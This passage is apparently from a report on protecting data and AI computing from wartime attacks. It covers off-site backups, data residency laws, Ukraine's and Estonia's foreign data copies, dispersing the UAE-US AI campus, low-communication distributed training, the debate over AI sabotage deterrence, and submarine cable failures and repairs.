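### Spare computers and lost data

Spare computing capacity does not by itself protect data. A working server in another city cannot restore a customer's records if the only copy was on a disk that burned. The technology commentator Maxim Gorshenin similarly explains in BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» не сможет восстановить почти 3% клиентских данных после атак на ЦОДы* (2026) why keeping 10% of computing power in reserve does not guarantee that information will survive.

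Yandex's experience supports this. The company said that cloud customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Открытые системы's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных* (2026). It is unclear whether the company's figure of 2.84% for permanent losses is a share of client data, as the Russian report describes it, or of the data that the strikes affected, as The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it. The second would be a smaller amount. Yandex has an interest in emphasising what its customers failed to do. It had just changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as force majeure, an event outside its control for which it accepts no liability.

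Even so, the company evidently thought leaving backup to customers had been a mistake. It now turns backup on for every new virtual machine unless the customer declines. This is probably one of the cheapest improvements any provider could make, as long as the copies go to a distant site. Yandex says it is also spreading its cloud across new, independent locations in different parts of Russia.

### Practising for the loss of a site

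A small oversight can make a recovery plan fail. For example, if the system that checks passwords ran only in the destroyed building, staff may be unable to log in to the standby site. Drills help staff find such problems before an attack.

Some companies even switch off a real data centre as a test. Dropbox unplugged one, and the engineer Lalak (2025) described five years of similar tests at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. These included physically shutting down and restarting the servers, and checking that the remaining sites had enough capacity for the most important services. Companies that regularly run such tests can switch to their other sites quickly in a real emergency, because their staff have done it before and their software has already been tested.

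Most drills cover a single failure. A testing guide that Yandex Cloud updated in August 2026, two months before the strikes, takes customers through the loss of one availability zone. A wartime drill would remove every zone in the region, along with the web console. Staff would then rebuild the service from copies stored elsewhere and time the recovery. For a small company, this might take a weekend and a few rented servers, so a company that can't afford a standby site could still afford the drill.

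### Laws that keep data at home

Many customers can't choose a country for their copies on safety alone. During the March outage, AWS recommended moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific, "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements", according to a copy of its notice on Sentivel. Data residency requirements are laws or contracts that specify where an organisation may store its data.

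Such rules vary in how much they restrict backups. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to keep its citizens' personal data in databases inside the country, and in 2025 it tightened its ban on collecting that data directly into foreign databases. Companies can still send copies abroad in some cases if they notify the regulator. The UAE's central bank requires banks to keep their master records in the country. A stricter UAE law from 2019 bars hospitals from storing health data abroad or transferring it there unless an exception applies.

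A law that requires one copy of the data to stay at home still allows a foreign backup, but a ban on any copy leaving the country keeps every copy within the area that one war could reach. This may be tolerable in a large country such as Russia, where a company can put a copy in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Bahrain is only about 50 km long, so no second site there can be far from the first.

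In March, a UAE hospital that could not use an exception could still have kept a copy of its data in its own building or in Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud regions in the country. Any of these copies would have helped after Amazon's zones were lost, though all would have been within range of the same drones.

### Ukraine's transfer of state data in 2022

Ukrainian law had kept government data out of commercial clouds, and most of the data was on servers inside the country. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law to allow cloud storage. On the day of the invasion, Ukraine's ambassador in London met Amazon staff to identify the most important records, including the population, land and tax registers.

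Amazon flew rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland, and couriers took them to Ukraine, where officials loaded them with data and sent them back. By Amazon's count, the Ukrainian government, universities and companies had moved about ten petabytes by the middle of the year. Sending the same amount over a single internet link of ten gigabits a second would have taken about three months. Microsoft also moved government systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe, and reported that Russia had aimed one of its early cruise missiles at a government data centre.

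Both companies sell cloud services, so they had reason to present the transfer as a success. But the main facts are not in dispute, and the Ukrainian state kept paying pensions and registering property throughout the war. It is harder to say how much the state would have lost without the transfer, because some of the buildings that held the original data may have survived.

Ukraine's foreign backups did not prevent a cyberattack from shutting down the justice ministry's registers in December 2024. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted backups in Poland as well. The ministry restored the registers over the following weeks, so some copies must have survived. A backup abroad needs its own passwords and administrators, or an intruder may be able to delete it remotely.

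Ukraine had land borders with friendly countries and changed its law before the attack began. A state that waits until it is attacked to change its law may find its airport closed and its internet links overloaded.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia, which borders Russia and has many public records that exist only in digital form, prepared much earlier. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state databases in a government-run data centre there. The databases include the population register, the land register, court files and state treasury records. The site is also designed to run some services if the systems in Estonia fail.

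This arrangement is called a data embassy, although it is not a diplomatic mission. The treaty bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the rooms without Estonia's permission and protects the data and equipment from search and seizure. Estonia keeps legal control of its records while they are in another country. With an ordinary cloud contract, it would have had to rely on the provider's promises and the host country's courts.

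Luxembourg is about 1,600 km from Tallinn, so a signal needs at least 16 milliseconds for the round trip. That is too slow for many busy databases to copy synchronously, but copying with a short delay works well for records such as land titles, which do not change often.

The data embassy has not had to take over from systems in Estonia during a war, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would do so. Its immunity binds Luxembourg but not an attacker, so its main protection against missiles is its location in a NATO country far from the Russian border. Bahrain's experience shows why location matters. In 2018 it passed a law allowing foreign customers' data in its data centres to remain under the law of their home countries, partly to attract this kind of business. Eight years later, Iranian attacks destroyed the only copies of some customers' data there.

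### Local control or foreign backup

Governments have good reasons to want their data at home. Their own courts and police can protect it, and no foreign government can easily cut them off from it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data the companies control, even if it is stored abroad. Providers can also withdraw, as Amazon and Microsoft partly did from Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. And a country that relies on foreign data centres can suffer from a war it has no part in, as Kazakhstan and Serbia did in October.

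The argument for keeping a copy abroad is that an enemy able to reach one data centre in a country can often reach all of them. Legal control is of little use if the data no longer exists. Russia's data location rules helped to concentrate data in places that Ukraine had reason to attack, although they did not cause the Yandex outage. Two federal systems, which track veterinary certificates and pesticides, went into emergency mode after the third strike, and the agency that runs them blamed a power failure in the Vladimir region.

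Most of these objections apply to relying on a foreign site for everyday service, and they are weaker against keeping a spare copy there. If a government runs its systems at home and keeps a backup abroad, a hostile host can withhold or delete the backup but cannot stop the service. The country is then in danger only if it loses both its home systems and the backup.

An owner can reduce the risk of spying by encrypting data before sending it abroad and keeping the keys, so that the host cannot read the files it stores. The keys then need as much protection as the data, because a backup is useless if the only key is destroyed. A government could keep copies of the keys in several of its ordinary embassies. Running a live service abroad requires more trust in the host, because computers normally have to decrypt data to work on it.

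It therefore makes sense for most hospitals, banks and ministries to run their services at home and keep an encrypted copy in a country unlikely to be drawn into the same war. The few records a state cannot function without may also justify a standby system abroad, like Estonia's. Governments would have to permit this and name the acceptable countries in peacetime, because the first full copy can take weeks to make.

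## Splitting large AI campuses into smaller sites

An ordinary cloud service can move to another site if a copy of its data is already there. An AI campus is harder to divide because operators put tens of thousands of processors in one place to work on a single job. The UAE had begun building one of the world's largest AI campuses before the war started, and it now has to decide how much of the unbuilt part to put elsewhere.

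### The plan for the UAE campus

The Emirati and American presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on ten square miles (26 square kilometres) in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and run it with several American companies. It would use nuclear, solar and gas power. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion.

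In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was a potential target. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times. Two people expected the first phase to stay at its original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest to move to several other sites. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground, and the redesign included air defences.

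G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. This neither confirms nor contradicts the reported changes, because the first phase was going to continue anyway. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan.

On 8 December Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was preparing them for service and mobilising for the next phase. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also due to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the north-east. That project is separate, so it is not evidence that the UAE has split the campus, and the government does not appear to have announced a decision. But 200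 MW is only 4% of the planned capacity, so most of the campus could still be built elsewhere without abandoning a finished building.

### How much dispersal reduces the damage

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) advises Gulf states not to concentrate gigawatts of computing in a single cluster. By his figures, about 5% of the drones that Iran had launched by 6 May hit something (253 of 5,208).

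Suppose an attacker sends 40 drones, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through. In the worst case, all the buildings on a single campus share a power or cooling system, and one hit stops everything. If the operator had five independent sites instead, and the attacker divided the drones equally, each site would face eight. The third row of this table assumes that five sites are harder to defend, so that twice as many drones get through:

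| Arrangement | Drones that get through | Chance of losing everything | Average capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus with shared systems | 5% | 87% | 87% |
| Five independent sites | 5% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Five independent sites, weaker defences | 10% | 6% | 57% |

Dispersal greatly reduces the chance of a total outage, even with weaker defences. If the attacker sent all 40 drones to one of the five sites, they would probably shut it down, but the other four would keep working. An operator can get some of the same benefit on one campus by spacing the buildings widely and giving each group of buildings its own power and cooling.

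The weaker defences in the third row are a realistic concern, because every site needs its own radars, interceptors and crews. Soliman notes that defending a whole country is typically harder than defending a few small targets. Each site would still be a large target even at a fifth of the size of the original campus.

Sites spread across the UAE would all remain within Iran's range, just as Yandex's sites were within Ukraine's. Dispersal within the country therefore protects better against a single successful strike than against a long campaign. To withstand a long campaign, the operator would need some of its capacity abroad. Officials are considering underground sites in the mountains of the north and north-east, where the rock would give extra protection, but those mountains are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so there would be less warning of an attack.

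### Why training favours one place

A language model contains parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training software has the model predict text and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the usual method, groups of processors hold identical copies of the model, and each works on different text. In each step, every group calculates how it would change each parameter. The groups then average their results, make the same change to every copy and start the next step.

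During a large training run, groups of chips repeatedly exchange results, and every group has to wait for the slowest. The connections within a campus are very fast, but the cables between campuses usually carry much less data.

For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it over a link that carries one terabit a second takes 16 seconds. If each step needs ten seconds of computing, exchanging changes after every step would leave the processors idle for more than 60% of the time. If the sites exchanged changes only every 300 steps, they would compute for 3,000 seconds and then wait for 16, leaving the processors idle for about 0.5% of the time.

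Distance has little effect on this, since 300 km between sites adds only about three milliseconds to a round trip. The UAE could therefore put sites at opposite ends of the country without noticeably changing the calculation. The limit is the link's capacity, and a rich company can buy more. With 100 times the capacity, the transfer would take 0.16 seconds. In 2023, Google used its own network to train its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, which exchanged results at every step.

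But a faster link does not help if a missile destroys one of the sites. The others would stop at the next exchange, waiting for results that never came. They could resume only after software removed the destroyed site from the run.

### Training with less communication

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps. Site m ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ, and reports the difference:

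Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model, which they all copy before the next round. The update also has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this gives a much better model than simple averaging.

If the sites communicate every 500 training steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data in total. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model slightly worse.

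Later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo, from January 2025, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the link doesn't have to carry everything at once. SparseLoCo, from August 2025, sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of SparseLoCo in which each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values, each rounded to two bits.

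These methods were designed to save bandwidth. In the original DiLoCo and its streaming version, the sites still wait for one another. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes the wait, which makes it more relevant to a war. A central program called the syncer collects updates from whichever groups of processors respond. It can proceed with one group, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group recovering from a failure copies the current model and rejoins.

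| Method and year | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | Up to 400 million | Matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication |
| SparseLoCo, 2025 | 645 million | Prediction error (loss) of 2.741, against 2.739 for ordinary training and 2.803 for DiLoCo |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 88% useful computing time under heavy simulated failures, against 58% for ordinary training that can drop failed chips |
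| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Trained across four US regions, over 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Trained over ordinary internet links, with processors computing 94.5% of the time |

The SparseLoCo figures, from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), show that plain DiLoCo measurably reduced that model's quality and that SparseLoCo avoided nearly all of that reduction.

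*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the four-region run used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, against 198 for ordinary training. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for those trained the ordinary way. After further training to make the models more useful, the results were mixed. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6% on a test of knowledge, against 21.4% for the ordinary model, but in mathematics it scored 35.4%, against 23.8%.

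The failure simulation assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. Those chips came back after a delay, whereas a bombed site might be out of service for a year. However, Google also removed whole groups of processors during tests, and training continued. An operator that permanently lost one of eight equal sites should be able to continue training at about seven-eighths of the original speed, though it would have to reassign the lost site's share of the training data.

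The syncer needs protection too. Google ran it on ordinary processors, which it considered very reliable, but an attack could still destroy them. An operator expecting attacks would need a second syncer in another place, ready to take over. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a different approach, in which the copies of the model mix with one another and are only approximately the same. This approach handles delays and failed connections better, but the experiments only went up to about a billion parameters.

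Covenant-72B is the best evidence at a larger scale. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, had only 10 billion parameters but needed 8.3 minutes for each exchange. Covenant's participants also came and went during training, with at least 70 taking part over the run and an average of about 17 contributing to each round. A run that can handle this turnover can probably also withstand the loss of a site.

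Covenant scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it is not very demanding, and the two models were trained on different data. The results show that the method can produce a competent model of that size, but not how much better the model would have been if trained in one place with the same data and computing.

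The experiments are also small compared with a 5 GW campus. With 20 participants and the minimum of eight processors each, Covenant would have used 160 processors at a time, while a 100 MW site can hold tens of thousands. Some published models already exceed a trillion parameters. Splitting a large training run over several sites looks feasible, but an operator that split a whole campus would risk losing quality or speed at that scale. Making each site big enough to train a large model on its own would reduce that risk.

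### Serving users from several sites

Serving a finished model to users is much easier to split across sites than training it. A few racks can hold a complete copy and answer questions without exchanging data with other sites. If a site fails, the operator can send its users to another. Copying the trillion-parameter model to a new site takes the same 16 seconds over the one-terabit link, and the operator has to repeat the copy only when the model changes.

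An attack would leave an operator short of processors. If the operator also trains models, it can pause training at the surviving sites and use those processors to answer users' questions.

The stated purpose of the UAE campus suits dispersal. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the campus would let American companies serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 km of the UAE. Moving a building 200 km within the country adds about two milliseconds to a round trip, which no user would notice.

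Soliman argues that serving these markets from the Gulf has the advantage of shorter delays. He puts the round trip to South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. That difference matters for a spoken conversation, but less for a long written answer that takes many seconds to produce. In an emergency, most users would probably prefer a slightly slower answer from another continent to none.

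Soliman also expects a 5 GW cluster to train leading models, while a 500 MW site could serve a region. If he is right, the UAE could spread serving capacity widely across smaller sites and keep a few larger ones for training. Some training could move to the smaller sites too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and separate sites can generate the attempts much as they would answer users' questions.

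### What checkpoints save

A checkpoint, the saved state of a model in training, is about 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up two terabytes, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of them and the running averages that guide each update. Training could restart from the parameters without those averages, but it might be unstable at first.

Suppose 10,000 processors save a checkpoint every 30 minutes and send it to another city, which takes just under two minutes. A strike just before a transfer finished would destroy about 32 minutes of work, or 5,300 processor-hours, which is 0.025% of a 90-day run. If the checkpoints were stored only in the same building as the processors, the same strike could destroy up to 90 days of work.

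To resume a training run after a strike, the operator needs processors and off-site copies of the checkpoint, the training data, the software and a record of which data the model has already used. If the strike comes on day 60 of a 90-day run and the surviving site has half as many processors, the remaining 30 days of work will take about 60. If no site survives, the run cannot resume until the operator rents or buys more machines.

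With Decoupled DiLoCo, each site holds a nearly current copy of the model. In Google's tests, the groups shared each fragment of the model once every 24 steps, so losing one group would erase little beyond its most recent work. Checkpoints are still useful in case several sites fail or a software fault corrupts the shared model.

Each additional copy of the model also gives thieves and spies another chance to steal it. A company that splits training across five sites must guard a complete model at each of them. Encrypting the checkpoints does not protect the parameters while the processors are using them.

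### Replacing the chips

An operator can copy a model in minutes but has to buy new processors from a manufacturer. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of Yandex, whose three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Yandex says the machines survived. If fire or smoke had ruined them, Yandex could have restored its models from backups but would have struggled to find comparable machines to train new ones.

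The UAE used to need American permission for every purchase of advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the United States approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough to fill a 100 MW data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions for the UAE. An Emirati owner can now replace damaged chips without waiting for a licence, though a future American government could reverse the decision.

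Cost and delivery times are still obstacles. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion for a gigawatt, the first 200 MW would cost about $6 billion, probably mostly for computing equipment. Few owners would keep a second set of this equipment in a warehouse, because AI chips quickly lose value as better ones appear. It makes more sense to run the spare processors at another site.

Replacement chips need not be identical to those lost. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model on two generations of Google's chips at once, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest. The result was about as good as when every group waited for the others. An operator could therefore replace lost chips with whatever chips it could get, although mixing chips from different manufacturers would take more work.

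### Vulnerability as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a reason to doubt that protecting data centres is desirable, although most arguments about protecting them assume that it is. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with AI far more capable than people could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close. They might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centres if those failed. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured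 AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

For this deterrence to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk a war, and critics doubt all three. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine *AI Frontiers* in 2025 that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough. A breakthrough might come from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph, and a false alarm might lead to an attack on a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in the same magazine that deterrence does not require perfect information and is still the best option.

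Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and analysts at the RAND Corporation also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because a country with processors elsewhere can restart a training run from a checkpoint, whereas it cannot undo a nuclear war. A government that bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would also risk the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

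If the deterrence argument is right, hardening the most advanced training sites could be dangerous, because a rival that saw a huge underground campus under construction might attack before it was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly because each feared that the other might feel safe enough to strike first. Splitting a campus into smaller sites raises a similar problem, since a rival would have to destroy many sites to stop a training run that can continue without any one of them. It would also make a treaty limiting AI training harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more places to visit.

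The argument for leaving the largest training sites vulnerable does not extend to hospital records or a bank's servers. A government could in principle protect the sites that serve users and leave those training sites exposed. But the same processors can often both train models and serve users, and low-communication training makes it easier to combine smaller sites into one large training run. A rival might not believe that a well-protected network was being used only to serve users.

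If the critics are right, leaving a site vulnerable brings little safety and may invite an attack, so owners should harden and disperse their sites as far as the ordinary risk of war justifies. A country whose computing can survive a limited strike is also under less pressure to retaliate at once.

The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence for either side. Iran and Ukraine were already at war and were not trying to stop a superintelligence project. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Russia as nowhere near the forefront of AI. Ukraine's strikes do show that a country's nuclear weapons do not always protect its data centres. The UAE's response suggests that threats may not stop a determined builder. Soliman found from speaking to Gulf officials that they intended to continue, and Khazna has since finished the first buildings.

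For now, the deterrence argument applies to the few projects that might give one country a decisive lead. It gives the UAE little reason to leave exposed a campus that mainly serves users in the region. The argument would be more relevant if the later phases were used to train some of the world's most capable models.

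## Keeping separate cable routes to the outside world

Foreign backups and dispersed AI sites depend on long-distance cables, so even an undamaged data centre cannot serve customers abroad if those cables fail.

### From the data hall to the seabed

Suppose someone in Frankfurt opens a file stored in a data centre in the Gulf. The data leaves the server, passes through the building's meet-me room and travels to the coast through fibre in buried ducts. At a landing station, a small building near the shore, equipment combines it with other customers' traffic and sends it into a submarine cable. A landing station at the other end passes it to fibre on land.

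A submarine cable contains pairs of glass fibres, one fibre for each direction. The light carrying the data fades as it travels, so amplifiers strengthen it about every 60 to 100 km, using electricity fed from the landing stations. In deep water the cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Near the shore, where anchors and fishing gear can reach it, companies usually add steel armour and bury it. Lengths range from 131 km, for a link between Ireland and the United Kingdom, to 20,000 km, for the Asia America Gateway, according to *Submarine Cable 101* (2024), a guide from the telecoms research company TeleGeography.

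A break at any of these stages can cut the site off. Routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, continually exchange information about which destinations they can reach. When a path disappears, they switch to another, usually within seconds or minutes. But the protocol they use between networks does not check whether the new path has enough capacity, so diverted traffic can cause congestion elsewhere. If there is no other path, foreign users lose the service and copying to other regions stops. Local users may still be able to connect, unless the service relies on something abroad, such as a login system.

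### Seven cables, two routes

A shared-risk route is a stretch of seabed or land where one event could cut several cables at once. Suppose a country has six cables through one strait and a seventh overland to a neighbour. It has only two shared-risk routes, because a dragging anchor or a naval battle in the strait could disable all six sea cables.

Capacity matters as well. Suppose each sea cable can carry 4 terabits a second and normally carries 2, while the land link can carry 3 and also normally carries 2. Total traffic is then 14 terabits a second:

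| What fails | Capacity left (terabits a second) | Share of normal traffic that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One sea cable | 23 | 100% |
| Three sea cables | 15 | 100% |
| Four sea cables | 11 | 79% |
| All six sea cables | 3 | 21% |
| The land link | 24 | 100% |

The country could lose half its six sea cables and still have enough capacity, but losing all the cables in the strait would leave it with about a fifth of what it needs. Adding a seventh cable through the strait would not change that. The land link would need nearly five times its present capacity to carry all the traffic, although it could already carry the most important fifth if operators had agreed beforehand which traffic to prioritise.

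Customers often cannot tell how many separate routes they have. In *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down*, an article for the Internet Society, Ponraj warns that cables may look geographically diverse on paper and still depend on shared physical infrastructure. A data-centre owner that buys connections from two companies may get two fibres in the same trench. The owner needs to ask both companies for maps of the whole path, including the land sections, and its contracts need to forbid them from moving its circuits without notice.

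### The Red Sea cuts of 2024 and 2025

On 24 February 2024, three of the 14 cables in the Red Sea were reported faulty: AAE-1, Europe India Gateway and Seacom. About 90% of communications between Europe and Asia pass through the Red Sea, according to TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults*. HGC Global Communications, an internet provider that used the three cables, estimated that they carried about 25% of the region's traffic, according to Al Arabiya's *Houthi-sunk ship Rubymar's anchor likely severed Red Sea internet cables* (2024).

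In *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, Doug Madory of the network-monitoring company Kentik used changes in internet routes to time the cuts. He found one burst of disruption at 09:46 UTC, mostly in East Africa, which Seacom serves, and another at 09:51 along AAE-1's path towards Southeast Asia. EIG had been out of service since December, so its second break had little effect. If one anchor cut both working cables while drifting at a metre a second, it travelled only about 300 metres between them.

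The damage affected networks very differently. A Saudi research institute that relied on a single international carrier, Tata, lost its route altogether when Seacom failed. Etisalat, one of the UAE's two main operators, lost two carriers on one of its routes but replaced them with others.

The September 2025 Red Sea cuts involved four cables. Fortune (2025) reported that two of them, SMW4 and IMEWE, had faults near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, and that Kuwait had announced the failure of a third, FALCON. *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (Madory, 2025) added a fourth, EIG. Microsoft kept its traffic moving over other routes but warned customers of longer delays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025).

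Madory's measurements suggest that Microsoft was among the less affected cloud companies, although it got most of the press attention because it had published a warning. Delays also rose between Amazon's regions in Bahrain and Singapore, between its regions in Mumbai and Frankfurt, and between Google's region in Qatar and one of Amazon's in India. In the UAE, traffic from the carrier Arelion to the operator du fell to zero. But total traffic in the affected countries changed only slightly, because several large cables in the same sea still worked.

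The extra delay depends on the length of the detour. Data can travel from Asia to Europe around southern Africa, or eastwards across the Pacific and the United States. A detour of 10,000 km adds about 100 milliseconds to a round trip, which hardly matters for a nightly backup if the new path has enough capacity.

### The Baltic cuts

On 17 and 18 November 2024 two Baltic cables failed, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other, C-Lion1, between Finland and Germany. The first had provided about a third of Lithuania's internet capacity, but operators moved the traffic to other routes. Investigators focused on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese cargo ship that had dragged its anchor through the area. Sweden's accident investigators reported in April 2025 that they could not determine whether the crew had released the anchor deliberately.

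On 25 December 2024 a power cable and four data cables failed in and around the Gulf of Finland. Finland seized the tanker Eagle S and charged three of its officers, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction. In January 2025 a ship damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden. A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage and concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage.

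| Incident | Data cables | Effect on traffic | Repair time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, February 2024 | 3, one already broken | Some networks lost their only route, others switched | Six months | Probably the anchor of a ship that missiles had hit |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | 4 | Longer delays, little loss of total traffic | Five months for three; the fourth still broken in March 2026 | Probably a ship's anchor |
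| Baltic, November 2024 | 2 | Mostly rerouted | About ten days | Ship's anchor, intent unproven |
| Baltic, December 2024 | 4 | Little disruption | About two weeks for C-Lion1 | Ship's anchor suspected, intent unproven |
| Baltic, January 2025 | 1 | Mostly rerouted | About a month | Ship's anchor, accidental |

The Red Sea repair times come from *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis by TeleGeography's research director, which attributes the delays to Houthi attacks and restrictions on repair permits. The Houthis control much of northern Yemen and had been firing at passing ships. In the Baltic, repair ships worked in peaceful waters with help from nearby governments. The physical damage was similar in both seas, so access probably explains most of the difference in repair times.

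Early forecasts can therefore be badly wrong. In September 2025, Gulf News (2025) gave an estimate of two to six weeks for the Red Sea repairs. Earlier that year, a crew had restored PEACE, another cable in the area, in about three weeks, so the estimate had some basis.

### Accidents

Submarine cables break about 200 times a year worldwide, and fishing boats and dragging anchors cause two-thirds of the faults, according to *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025). The public rarely notices because most companies spread their traffic over several cables. Ways to reduce accidents include burying cables, marking them on charts and warning ships that slow down above them.

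Seabed geology and permit rules can force companies to lay cables close together, where one anchor can cut several, so simultaneous failures are not in themselves evidence of an attack. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that experts came to favour an anchor as the explanation for the September 2025 cuts. About 15 cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, where the water is shallow.

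War makes such accidents more likely. Houthi missiles had struck the Rubymar, the ship suspected in the 2024 case, and its crew had dropped anchor and abandoned it, leaving it to drift. TechCentral's *Houthi-sunk ship likely snapped Red Sea internet cables* (2024) reports that a cable trade group considered its anchor the most likely cause. If that is right, the attackers cut the cables unintentionally by hitting a ship, and a government could lose cables in a war even if neither side was trying to cut them.

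### Sabotage

Protection against accidents helps less against sabotage, because a saboteur can target several cables at once, strike while one is already under repair, or come back after the repair ship has left. A spare cable a few kilometres away may escape a drifting anchor, but a navy that can reach one cable can usually reach the other. The spare route has to run through waters or territory that the same attacker would find hard to reach.

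Proving intent is difficult because a deliberate cut with an anchor looks much like an accident. Claims about the cause also tend to come early and from interested parties. For example, Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that Syria's state telecoms operator blamed an "act of sabotage" for damage to its cable to Egypt, which severely disrupted the internet across the country. Courts and insurers need to know the cause, but a data-centre operator can plan without it because the traffic needs another path either way.

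### How crews repair a cable

Engineers first send pulses of light down the fibre from a landing station and time the reflections to estimate where the break is. A repair crew then loads spare cable onto a ship, obtains permits and sails to the site. The crew hooks the cable, lifts it on board, cuts out the damaged section and joins in a new piece. They then lower the cable, rebury it if necessary and test it.

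The *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience Report of the Working Groups* (2026), published by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, gives typical times for each stage of a cable repair. Finding the fault takes one to three days, preparing the ship three to five, sailing two to five and joining the fibres one to three. With the remaining steps, a routine repair takes one to three weeks. But the average time before a repair starts rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024, although the numbers of repairs and repair ships stayed stable.

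Permits are one cause of repair delays, because a state can set conditions for foreign ships within 12 nautical miles (22 km) of its coast. Distance is another. Africa has one permanent, dedicated repair ship, based in Cape Town, which needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent. Repair ships are also ageing. Mauldin estimates that replacing 15 ships and adding five by 2040 would require an investment of about $3 billion.

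Cable repair crews are very exposed in a war because their ship has to stay almost still for 24 hours or more while specialists make each joint. It cannot simply move away when a drone or missile approaches.

### The Gulf in 2026

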